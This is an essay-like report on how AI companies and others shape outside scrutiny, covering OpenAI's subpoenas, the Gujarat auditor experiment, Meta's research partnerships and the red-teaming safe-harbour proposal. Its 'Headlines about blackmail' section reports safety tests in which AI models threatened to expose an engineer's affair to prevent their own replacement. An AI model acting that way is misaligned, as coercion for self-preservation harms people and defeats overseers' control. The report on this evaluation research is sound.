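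OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal battle with Elon Musk, who was challenging its move away from its original non-profit structure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with others who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that delivery by a sheriff is normal and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

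Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Encode told OpenAI it would not hand anything over, and had heard nothing further by October. Calvin waited to speak publicly until SB 53 became law because he did not want a dispute with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money. If a rival had secretly funded its critics, that would have been relevant to the lawsuit, which Encode had chosen to take part in. Some of OpenAI's other requests fit the stated purpose poorly. It asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which Musk's lawsuit was not about. Johnston said it asked him for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. He wrote that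 he would have told them no "had they just asked if I'm funded by Musk".

The request for journalists' names could have affected people outside the lawsuit. A former employee who had spoken to both Johnston and a reporter might have appeared in the documents. Even if OpenAI never intended to find leakers, the request would have given potential sources a reason to stay quiet.

OpenAI's requests could harm the people who received them even if a judge would not have enforced every one. Johnston managed to avoid handing over everything OpenAI wanted, but every insurer he approached refused him legal cover, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. At least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. In Futurism, Johnston called it "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address and questions for him.

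Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He accepted that Musk was out to get the company, but thought OpenAI could fight him using what was already public.

The subpoenas did not silence OpenAI's critics in general. Encode and The Midas Project both went public, and in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a new coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Groups that decided to keep quiet would not show up in this record.

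OpenAI also complained privately to NBC News about its report on the subpoenas, objecting that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the reporter through a fellowship, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). One of Tarbell's donors is the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI and featured in the story. Tarbell has also supported reporting at other outlets, including Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times, according to *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025).

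It is fair to worry that money from OpenAI's opponents might make a story harsher, just as OpenAI's money might soften one. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that NBC disclosed the connection and that Tarbell says neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. OpenAI makes much the same promise about TBPN, but it owns the show, whereas Tarbell does not own NBC.

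### Headlines about blackmail

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page safety report with Claude Opus 4. One test in the report placed the model in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that a newer AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement, and in one version it did so in 84 per cent of trials.

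Anthropic explained it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with decision-makers by email. News outlets ran headlines saying the model "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". Some social media users said the results made them trust both the model and Anthropic less.

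A month later Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reported a similar test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The first headlines had therefore singled out Anthropic, which had published the earlier test, for behaviour that rival models shared.

Goldman worried that the backlash would make other companies less open. Her two examples do not show that it did, because both companies acted before Anthropic's report came out and so had other reasons. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its report on the model weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

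Anthropic went on publishing unflattering results, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their research models. These disclosures suggest that harsh coverage did not stop the companies from reporting bad news, though they might have told the public more if they had expected calmer coverage.

Reporters can penalise companies less for candour while still reporting bad news. They could open an article about the blackmail test by saying that the company was fictional, that the model's choices were limited, and that nobody yet knew how other models would behave. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, told readers that detailed safety reports are mainly useful to specialists like him. That is a reason for companies to publish the reports in full and for journalists to explain them to everyone else.

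### Evidence from business journalism and AI news

Research on whether companies punish their critics is more thorough for finance than for AI. For *Meet the Press* (2022), Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and held 18 follow-up interviews. The journalists described pushback from companies after unfavourable articles, including loss of access to management. They also regarded holding companies to account as one of their most important aims. Because a survey records only what journalists remember and are willing to say, it cannot show how often they softened a story to avoid trouble.

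In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, Chen and Matsumoto (2006) looked for evidence that managers punish critical stock analysts, without relying on anyone's account. Analysts publish both advice on whether to buy a company's shares and forecasts of its profits. If managers tell friendly analysts more, those analysts' forecasts should become more accurate relative to other analysts' after they recommend the shares.

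The two researchers found this pattern in the years before October 2000, when a US rule called Regulation FD began barring listed companies from giving important information to selected analysts and investors before the public. Favourable analysts then lost their advantage. This change is the strongest part of the evidence, because if those analysts had simply been better at forecasting or known the companies better, they should have kept their advantage under the new rule.

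The result supports the idea that companies reward favourable coverage with information when they are free to do so, but it does not show how AI companies treat reporters. The same test would be hard to repeat with reporters, because Regulation FD generally does not cover what a company tells journalists and nobody scores their articles against a later profit figure.

Content analyses classify large numbers of articles to show who and what AI news is about. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch. Articles also linked AI with dangers more often and gave more prominence to experts and political leaders.

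*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that companies largely set the subject of British news coverage of AI. Nearly 60 per cent of the 760 articles it examined, from six outlets, were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, about twice the share from universities.

The studies suggest that companies strongly influenced which AI stories appeared in 2018, and that coverage became more worried after ChatGPT. Neither study measured reporters' access to companies, so reporters may write about product launches because a company offered an interview or because readers want to know about new products. Both studies predate the attacks by AI agents in 2026, which gave reporters far more material that companies had not chosen.

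### Reporting without the company's help

Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for *Empire of AI*, despite the withdrawn invitation. Farrow also relied on insiders, some of whom felt that OpenAI had covered things up or deliberately left them undocumented. Part of his investigation concerned a law firm's inquiry into Altman's dismissal. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that he also found that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, which anyone could have checked without the company's help.

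Former employees can also speak out in court filings. Fortune reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked a judge for permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission.

Lawsuits can force companies to release documents that no reporter could obtain. Musk's case revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept a journal. In March 2026 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the journal to the publishers suing it over copyright, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about such cases. She also ordered the company to produce 88 million chat logs once it had protected users' identities. She found that OpenAI's official witness had not prepared properly and that his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026)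 reports that in May she ordered OpenAI to hand over Altman's and Brockman's testimony from the Musk trial, which OpenAI had won.

A company cannot control what reporters publish by refusing interviews. Refusing may make coverage harsher, because a reporter who hears only from unhappy former staff is less likely to learn the company's reasons for its decisions. Karen Hao's article on OpenAI, for which she had access in 2019, and her later book, for which she had little, were both highly critical.

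But these other routes have limits. Leakers choose what to reveal, sometimes have grievances, and can lose their jobs. Courts are slow, and the publishers were still arguing over evidence more than two years after the first lawsuit. Documents that one side gives the other may remain confidential. A judge can order a company to produce a journal or chat logs only if they are relevant to an existing lawsuit.

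Unreleased models are the hardest for reporters to cover. A former employee can describe an argument over whether a model was safe, but a reporter who wants to test the model must wait for its release or accept the company's terms for early access.

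## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who picks and pays

It is hard to tell whether AI companies change what evaluators and reporters publish by choosing and rewarding them. Researchers were able to measure this effect among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by returning to the factories and repeating the auditors' readings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in 2009 and 2010 that changed how about half of 473 factories got their auditors. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent at those factories, which also polluted less.

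### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to send a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid a certified audit firm, whose staff had to visit the factory in three seasons and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke.

The rules looked strict. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke auditors' certificates for inaccurate reports. A factory that filed no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

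Many auditors charged so little that they seemed not to be doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the court to scrap the scheme because the regulator did nothing with the reports. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to act on them, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

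### The reformed system

The researchers designed a new system with the regulator. A lottery placed 233 factories in it and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
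3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to retake a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

An auditor who fell from the top half to the bottom quarter would have lost 17,500 rupees per audit. Across ten factories, that would have been 175,000 rupees, about seven times what a factory paid for an audit under the old system.

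Near the end of the second year, the engineers also retook readings at some factories under the old system, whose auditors were not expecting this. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 factories from both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded it, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the full limit, while the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range.

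The engineers' readings showed no such cluster, as they would have if factories had spent just enough on cleaning their smoke to stay legal, or if the state had set the limit at a level most could barely meet. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to hide a very clean result, so some were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

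| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A lottery |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Auditors still reported readings just under the particulate limit for far more factories than the engineers did.

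### What the lottery can and cannot show

A lottery decided which factories joined the new system, so the two groups could differ beforehand only by chance. If factories had volunteered, the cleaner ones might have been keener to join, and their auditors would have had less to hide. Before the reform, the two groups had similar fuels, waste volumes and records with the regulator. Fewer factories under the new system had one type of air filter, but a comparison of so many characteristics will usually show one or two differences by chance.

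Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second, so the researchers could also compare each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

However, the lottery gave each factory either the whole package of reforms or none of it. Testing every combination of the four reforms would have required 2⁴ = 16 groups of about 30 factories each, too few to measure each reform's effect precisely. Some of the reforms would probably also have failed alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, factories could look for a lenient one. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody checked their work, factories could bribe them.

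The evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks, is weaker. Reported pollution rose sharply at factories under the new system just as the bonus began, but the bonus was not assigned at random, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the rise. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after an unexpected repeat check. Both results suggest that checking mattered. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' power to choose their auditors, or how much came from ending their power to pay them.

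### Cleaner water, but little change in the air

Pollution at factories under the new system was lower by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants. In the published paper, however, most of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations, and even that estimate was only borderline significant on its own. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

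A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also widened the gap. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the average effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Other samples from the same factories, however, suggested that the high readings were real. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

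The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

### Later evidence from the same regulator

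Accurate information may achieve little if nobody acts on it. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) studied devices that sent live pollution readings from factories in the Gujarati city of Surat to the regulator. It found no difference in emissions between factories that sent readings and a comparison group. The regulator could not punish a factory based on these readings alone. The comparison factories were also installing the devices, which may have hidden an effect. EPIC India's *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems* adds that pollution fell across all 373 factories in the trial as a group, possibly because those due to join later cleaned up early.

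The regulator then used the devices to run a market in pollution permits, in which each factory had to hold enough permits to cover its emissions. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2023) reports that factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than those outside it.

Another experiment found that random assignment, though a good way to stop a factory from picking a lenient auditor, is a poor way to decide which factories to inspect. A lottery gave 481 of 960 factories extra visits from the regulator's own inspectors, more than doubling the number of inspections (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in their paper of the same name, found that compliance rose only slightly. They estimate that an inspection the regulator chose to make cut pollution three times as much as a random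 one, because the regulator sent inspectors to the factories it expected to be dirtiest.

In 2015 the regulator introduced the reforms across the state. Its software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL does not say whether the repeat checks and accuracy bonuses continued, or how accurate the audits have been since. The researchers warned that the effect might fade, for example if the checkers began colluding with the auditors. *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022), a government performance audit, criticised the scheme because its reports did not assess how polluting particular industries could be and because the information was not public.

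In 2025, India adopted national rules that bar environmental auditors from having financial ties to the businesses they audit. But factories can still hire auditors for their own compliance checks, and the rules do not address the conflict of interest this creates, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that projects will be assigned to auditors at random, though this may apply only to audits the government orders.

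Research on carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions, supports the Gujarat study's findings but is weaker evidence. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 offset projects and blamed auditors' failures largely on economic incentives and "an unconscious bias" towards the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). Verra, the registry that had certified the projects, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the two researchers picked projects they already knew to be flawed, out of 2,485. Verra is right that such a sample cannot show how often auditors fail. It also cannot show whether independently chosen auditors would have done better, which the Gujarat experiment did test.

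### Applying the result to AI evaluators

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argued for a similar reform in AI, with a regulator or accreditation body choosing the auditors, or a central fund paying them. The Gujarat experiment supports combining independent selection, central payment and checks on the auditors' work, but offers less support for making only one of these changes. METR refuses fees, but AI companies still choose whether to work with it, much as factories chose their auditors under Gujarat's old system. METR has still disputed a client's claims, but refusing fees may not be enough to keep every evaluator independent.

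The repeat checks would be harder to copy. An engineer can check a pollution reading by taking a second sample from the same chimney. How dangerous an AI model is can't be measured that way, and two competent evaluators may disagree about the same evidence. But many narrower findings have a right answer, such as a model's score on a fixed set of questions or whether a monitor covered every agent, and a second evaluator could recheck a random fifth of them. Paying for accuracy would work only for these findings. On matters of judgement, it would reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checked them, even if both were wrong.

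Pollution also has a legal limit, so the regulator could tell from an accurate reading whether a plant was breaking the law, and could punish the worst offenders. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so an honest report on a model may change little, as happened with the live readings in Surat. The legal limit also made cheating easier to spot because false readings clustered just below it, whereas softening a paragraph in a safety report leaves no such pattern.

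Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the study's first year 42 firms worked in it, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. But few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some of those specialise, such as SecureBio in biological risks. A lottery among three or four evaluators might pick one that specialises in the wrong field. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that having a public body appoint private auditors could cause delays and further limit the supply of auditors, and that those auditors might get less access than a public authority would.

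Because there are so few AI developers, an evaluator also can't easily avoid depending on one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that other fields often measure dependence by whether one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent. It could reach that number by also working for smaller AI companies or taking on other kinds of work.

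Evaluators who work inside AI companies need time to learn the companies' systems, so reassigning them by lottery every year would waste much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give evaluators more time to grow close to the staff they are judging.

The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's factories to accept an audit, whereas AI companies can usually refuse one. A company assigned an evaluator it feared could call off the evaluation. Even in Gujarat, about 30 per cent of the factories in the study filed no audit in a given year. Some thought they were exempt, and others risked a penalty. The reform did not lead more of them to file, and the researchers suspect that some especially dirty factories did not file under the old system.

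## Meta and the academics who studied its platforms

Researchers who study a social media platform usually cannot collect the data themselves, because the company holds it, whereas Gujarat's engineers could retake an auditor's readings. In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) contrast platform research with research on food and medicine, where scientists can analyse a product without the maker's help.

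Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, worked with 17 academics on studies of its role in the 2020 US election and promised not to block their results. But in 2021 it disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University (NYU) who were collecting data on its advertising without its permission.

### The terms of the 2020 election studies

Social Science One, which arranges for academics to use company data, chose Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of NYU to lead the election project. Stroud and Tucker picked the other 15 academics, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023).

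The academics and Meta's researchers defined the questions together, but the lead academics had the final say on how to analyse the data and what each paper said. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Only Meta's employees could handle the raw data, as King and Persily of Social Science One explained when they announced the project. The academics turned down temporary jobs at Meta that would have let them do so. They could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's staff ran it.

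*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that Meta could not block any results. Meta could still object if a paper threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. The academics had stronger publication rights than METR did in early 2026, when Anthropic could veto METR's reviews.

Meta let the academics switch off existing features or change the order of posts, but refused to let them invent new features that might reduce polarization. The experiments could therefore show that a particular change made little difference, but not whether Facebook could have designed something better.

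### What the first papers found

The first four papers appeared in July 2023, nearly three years after the election. In one experiment, Nyhan and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users fewer posts from people and groups who shared their politics. Such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what users saw. Eight measures of the users' political attitudes did not detectably change, and the researchers could rule out all but small effects. They cautioned that a three-month experiment could not measure the effects of using Facebook for years.

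In another experiment, Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept Facebook's usual algorithm. The chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarization.

Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization or meaningfully affect political attitudes. Some of the academics objected to the company's interpretation, and so did the journal *Science*, which had published three of the papers.

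Clegg's wording is easier to defend than the impression it leaves that Meta did not contribute to polarization. Few serious critics had claimed that social media alone caused it, and finding little evidence for that claim does not rule out that Meta contributed. The academics controlled their papers but not how Meta summarised them. However, Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, and held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

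### "Independence by permission"

The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He spent more than 500 hours watching meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts and internal documents. In a 2023 commentary in *Science*, "Independence by permission", he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for others.

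Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". But according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Wagner wrote that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

One of Wagner's examples is the order of the papers. He told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta's researchers had expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and had recommended finishing them first. As a result, the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions. But these experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to interest a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner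 did not claim to know Meta's motive.

The project could instead have published a broad study of how information spreads on Facebook first. According to a list by Tech Policy Press, that paper came out in December 2024, more than a year after the first four papers and a month after the next presidential election.

In Wagner's other example, the academics did not know that some data was available to them. Meta refused one team's request for records of who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they had not had such data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used it, and that another team on the project was working with a different kind of network data.

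This may have been a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees had told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more. AI evaluators want to work inside companies partly to avoid this problem.

Wagner saw no sign that Meta's researchers held back advice on methods. He told Hendrix that company researchers need legal protection so they can speak more freely about how a platform works. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes his conclusion that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

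### Emergency changes during the experiment

Meta changed Facebook's algorithm while the academics were studying it. After the US election on 3 November 2020, it made temporary changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues counted 63 such changes during the experiment on chronological feeds. The paper on that experiment had not reported them.

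The changes matter because Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual algorithm. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower with the algorithm. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent around that time. They concluded that the temporary changes might explain a considerable part of the algorithm's advantage.

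A rough calculation suggests how much. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, so that the share in the algorithmic feed averaged 59.1. The experiment ran for 91 days, the last 51 of them from election day onwards. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's normal level, x, by 24 per cent on each of those 51 days, then

(40x + 51 × 0.76x) / 91 = 59.1, so x ≈ 68.

Without the changes, the algorithm would have shown about 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 per cent less. This calculation assumes that the changes caused the whole drop and affected only the algorithmic feed. It also assumes that both studies measured the same thing, but Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with at least two reports for misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy.

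Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged this difference and said that the changes and the experiment did not cover exactly the same period. They also noted that false stories may have surged around the election, in which case the changes had a larger effect than they estimated.

The researchers who ran the experiment wrote in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to Heiss and Freiling, the researchers later acknowledged that the emergency changes could have affected their findings. The editors of *Science* considered the problem serious enough to publish an editorial alongside the criticism, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

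Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the research, and the company had an obvious reason to limit false claims after a disputed election. But readers could easily mistake a finding about Facebook's emergency algorithm for one about its normal algorithm. The academics had registered their plans in advance so that they could not quietly change them to get a better result. Meta had no such obligation, and the public still does not know exactly when it made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are studying it.

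AI evaluators face a similar risk if a developer changes a model or its safeguards during a test. A dated record of all changes would let them see which results each one affected.

### NYU's Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of NYU tried to study Facebook without its help. Volunteers installed the researchers' browser plug-in, which recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them. This gave the researchers evidence that Facebook had not selected, though only about what their volunteers saw.

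| | 2020 election studies | Ad Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | The academics and Meta together | The NYU researchers |
| Where the data came from | Meta's records, and surveys | Volunteers' browsers |
| Who handled the raw data | Meta's staff | The NYU researchers |
| What they could study | Experiments on users' feeds | Advertisements shown to volunteers |
| How the company could stop them | Refusing data or experiments, or objecting on privacy or legal grounds | Disabling their accounts |

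On 3 August 2021 Facebook said the researchers were "using unauthorized means to access and collect data", Business Insider reported. It disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and a lead engineer on the project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group that represented the two researchers. Facebook argued that the plug-in broke its terms of use, and said it had acted "in line with" the privacy programme required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

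Facebook had good reason to be careful about privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's quiz app collected data on millions of people, most of whom had never used the app. A volunteer who agrees to share what appears on her screen cannot consent for the other people whose details appear there.

In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021), the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau told Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook had wrongly suggested the settlement required its actions, and had since admitted that this was inaccurate. He also said Facebook had broken a promise to contact the agency in advance. According to Fortune (2021), he wrote that if Facebook had done so, the FTC would have explained that the settlement allowed exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest".

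The FTC's letter removed Facebook's strongest excuse but did not require Facebook to let the researchers continue. A company may enforce its terms of use without being ordered to. It is harder to tell whether Facebook was also punishing the researchers. Their research could embarrass the company, and Facebook gave a misleading reason for stopping them, but they had also collected data in a way it prohibited. The evidence of punishment would be stronger if Facebook had knowingly tolerated similar plug-ins from less critical researchers.

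### CrowdTangle and its replacement

Researchers and journalists could also use CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that showed how public posts were spreading, but *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* notes that Meta restricted data on how many people a post had reached. The paper also cites a New York Times report that someone who had overseen CrowdTangle left because the company did not want outsiders to have data they could use to "hold them accountable".

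Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, and offered the Meta Content Library instead. The new tool includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how often people viewed a post. But researchers must apply to use it and work inside a secure system run by Meta or the University of Michigan, according to SOMAR, the university's social media archive. Academics and non-profit researchers can apply, but most commercial newsrooms, many of which relied on CrowdTangle, cannot.

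The replacement may therefore be better for a university team studying many posts but worse for a reporter following a rumour on the day it spreads. Secure systems protect users' privacy, but they also let the company decide who can see the data.

Meta has also stopped updating the data that Bagchi and colleagues used. The data ends in October 2022, according to Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue*, so nobody can use it to repeat their analysis for the 2024 election.

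The EU has tried to make access depend less on a company's goodwill. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, but this helps only if a regulator is willing to enforce it. Heiss and Freiling report that many platforms have interpreted the rules too narrowly and have delayed or rejected applications without a clear explanation.

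### A safe harbour for AI researchers

After the FTC's letter, Alex Abdo of the Knight Institute called on Facebook to make a formal exception to its terms for research that protects privacy and serves the public interest, Verdict reported. Longpre and colleagues proposed something similar for AI companies in 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow agreed rules.

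AI researchers need protection because their safety tests can look like misuse. To learn whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for help, and the company's terms may forbid that request. An automated system may then suspend her account before anyone asks why she made it.

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers for testing its products in good faith, provided they followed its rules for reporting flaws. It could still act against anyone who stole users' data or used a test as cover for an attack. The technical part would protect researchers from losing their accounts for the same kind of work. To do this, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

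Companies can reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Having a university vouch for people reduces that risk but leaves out skilled testers who do not belong to an institution. Anyone can appeal, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for the result. If the company decides what counts as good faith, it can withdraw the protection from the researchers whose findings it likes least.

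OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection for security research when the proposal appeared. It mainly covered people who found conventional software flaws, such as a way into a company's servers, and was less clear for those who got a model to produce dangerous answers. None of the four appears to have adopted the whole proposal by 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks for people who probe AI models.

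If Facebook had made both promises in 2021, disabling the NYU accounts would have been much harder without first showing that the plug-in put people's privacy at risk. But a safe harbour only protects researchers who already have access to a product. It would not have given the election researchers Meta's raw data, and it would not give an AI evaluator access to an unreleased model.

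## Reporters and the US military: from Iraq to the Pentagon's press rules

Academics needed Meta's permission to run experiments on Facebook's feeds. Reporters who cover the US military also need permission to travel with a combat unit or enter the Pentagon. Researchers have compared coverage of the 2003 invasion of Iraq by reporters who traveled with units and reporters who didn't. Since 2025, US courts have had to decide when the government may take access away.

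### News that follows the argument among officials

Officials can narrow the news without threatening anyone. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, Bennett (1990) proposed that leading news organisations adjust the range of opinions they report to match the range among powerful officials. Under this hypothesis, known as indexing, news organisations also quote outside critics while officials disagree, but largely drop them once officials agree, even if most of the public sides with the critics.

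Bennett tested this on the New York Times' coverage of Nicaragua, where President Reagan wanted to arm rebels known as the contras. The House of Representatives resisted for about three years, then approved military aid in 1986 after a White House campaign that accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism. In polls, an average of almost 60 per cent of the public opposed Reagan's policy. Bennett argued that a watchdog newspaper should have given critics more space at that point, or at least as much as before.

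His coders read summaries of 2,148 news and opinion articles from January 1983 to October 1986 and recorded every opinion on the contra policy. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US government institutions and 139 from other Americans, including interest groups and polls. Congressional opposition fell from 19 per cent of the opinions to 5 per cent in the period that ended with the House vote. Opposition on the opinion pages also fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although three regular columnists kept attacking the policy. Across 17 periods, the correlation between congressional opposition and opposition on the opinion pages was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure (1 would be a perfect match).

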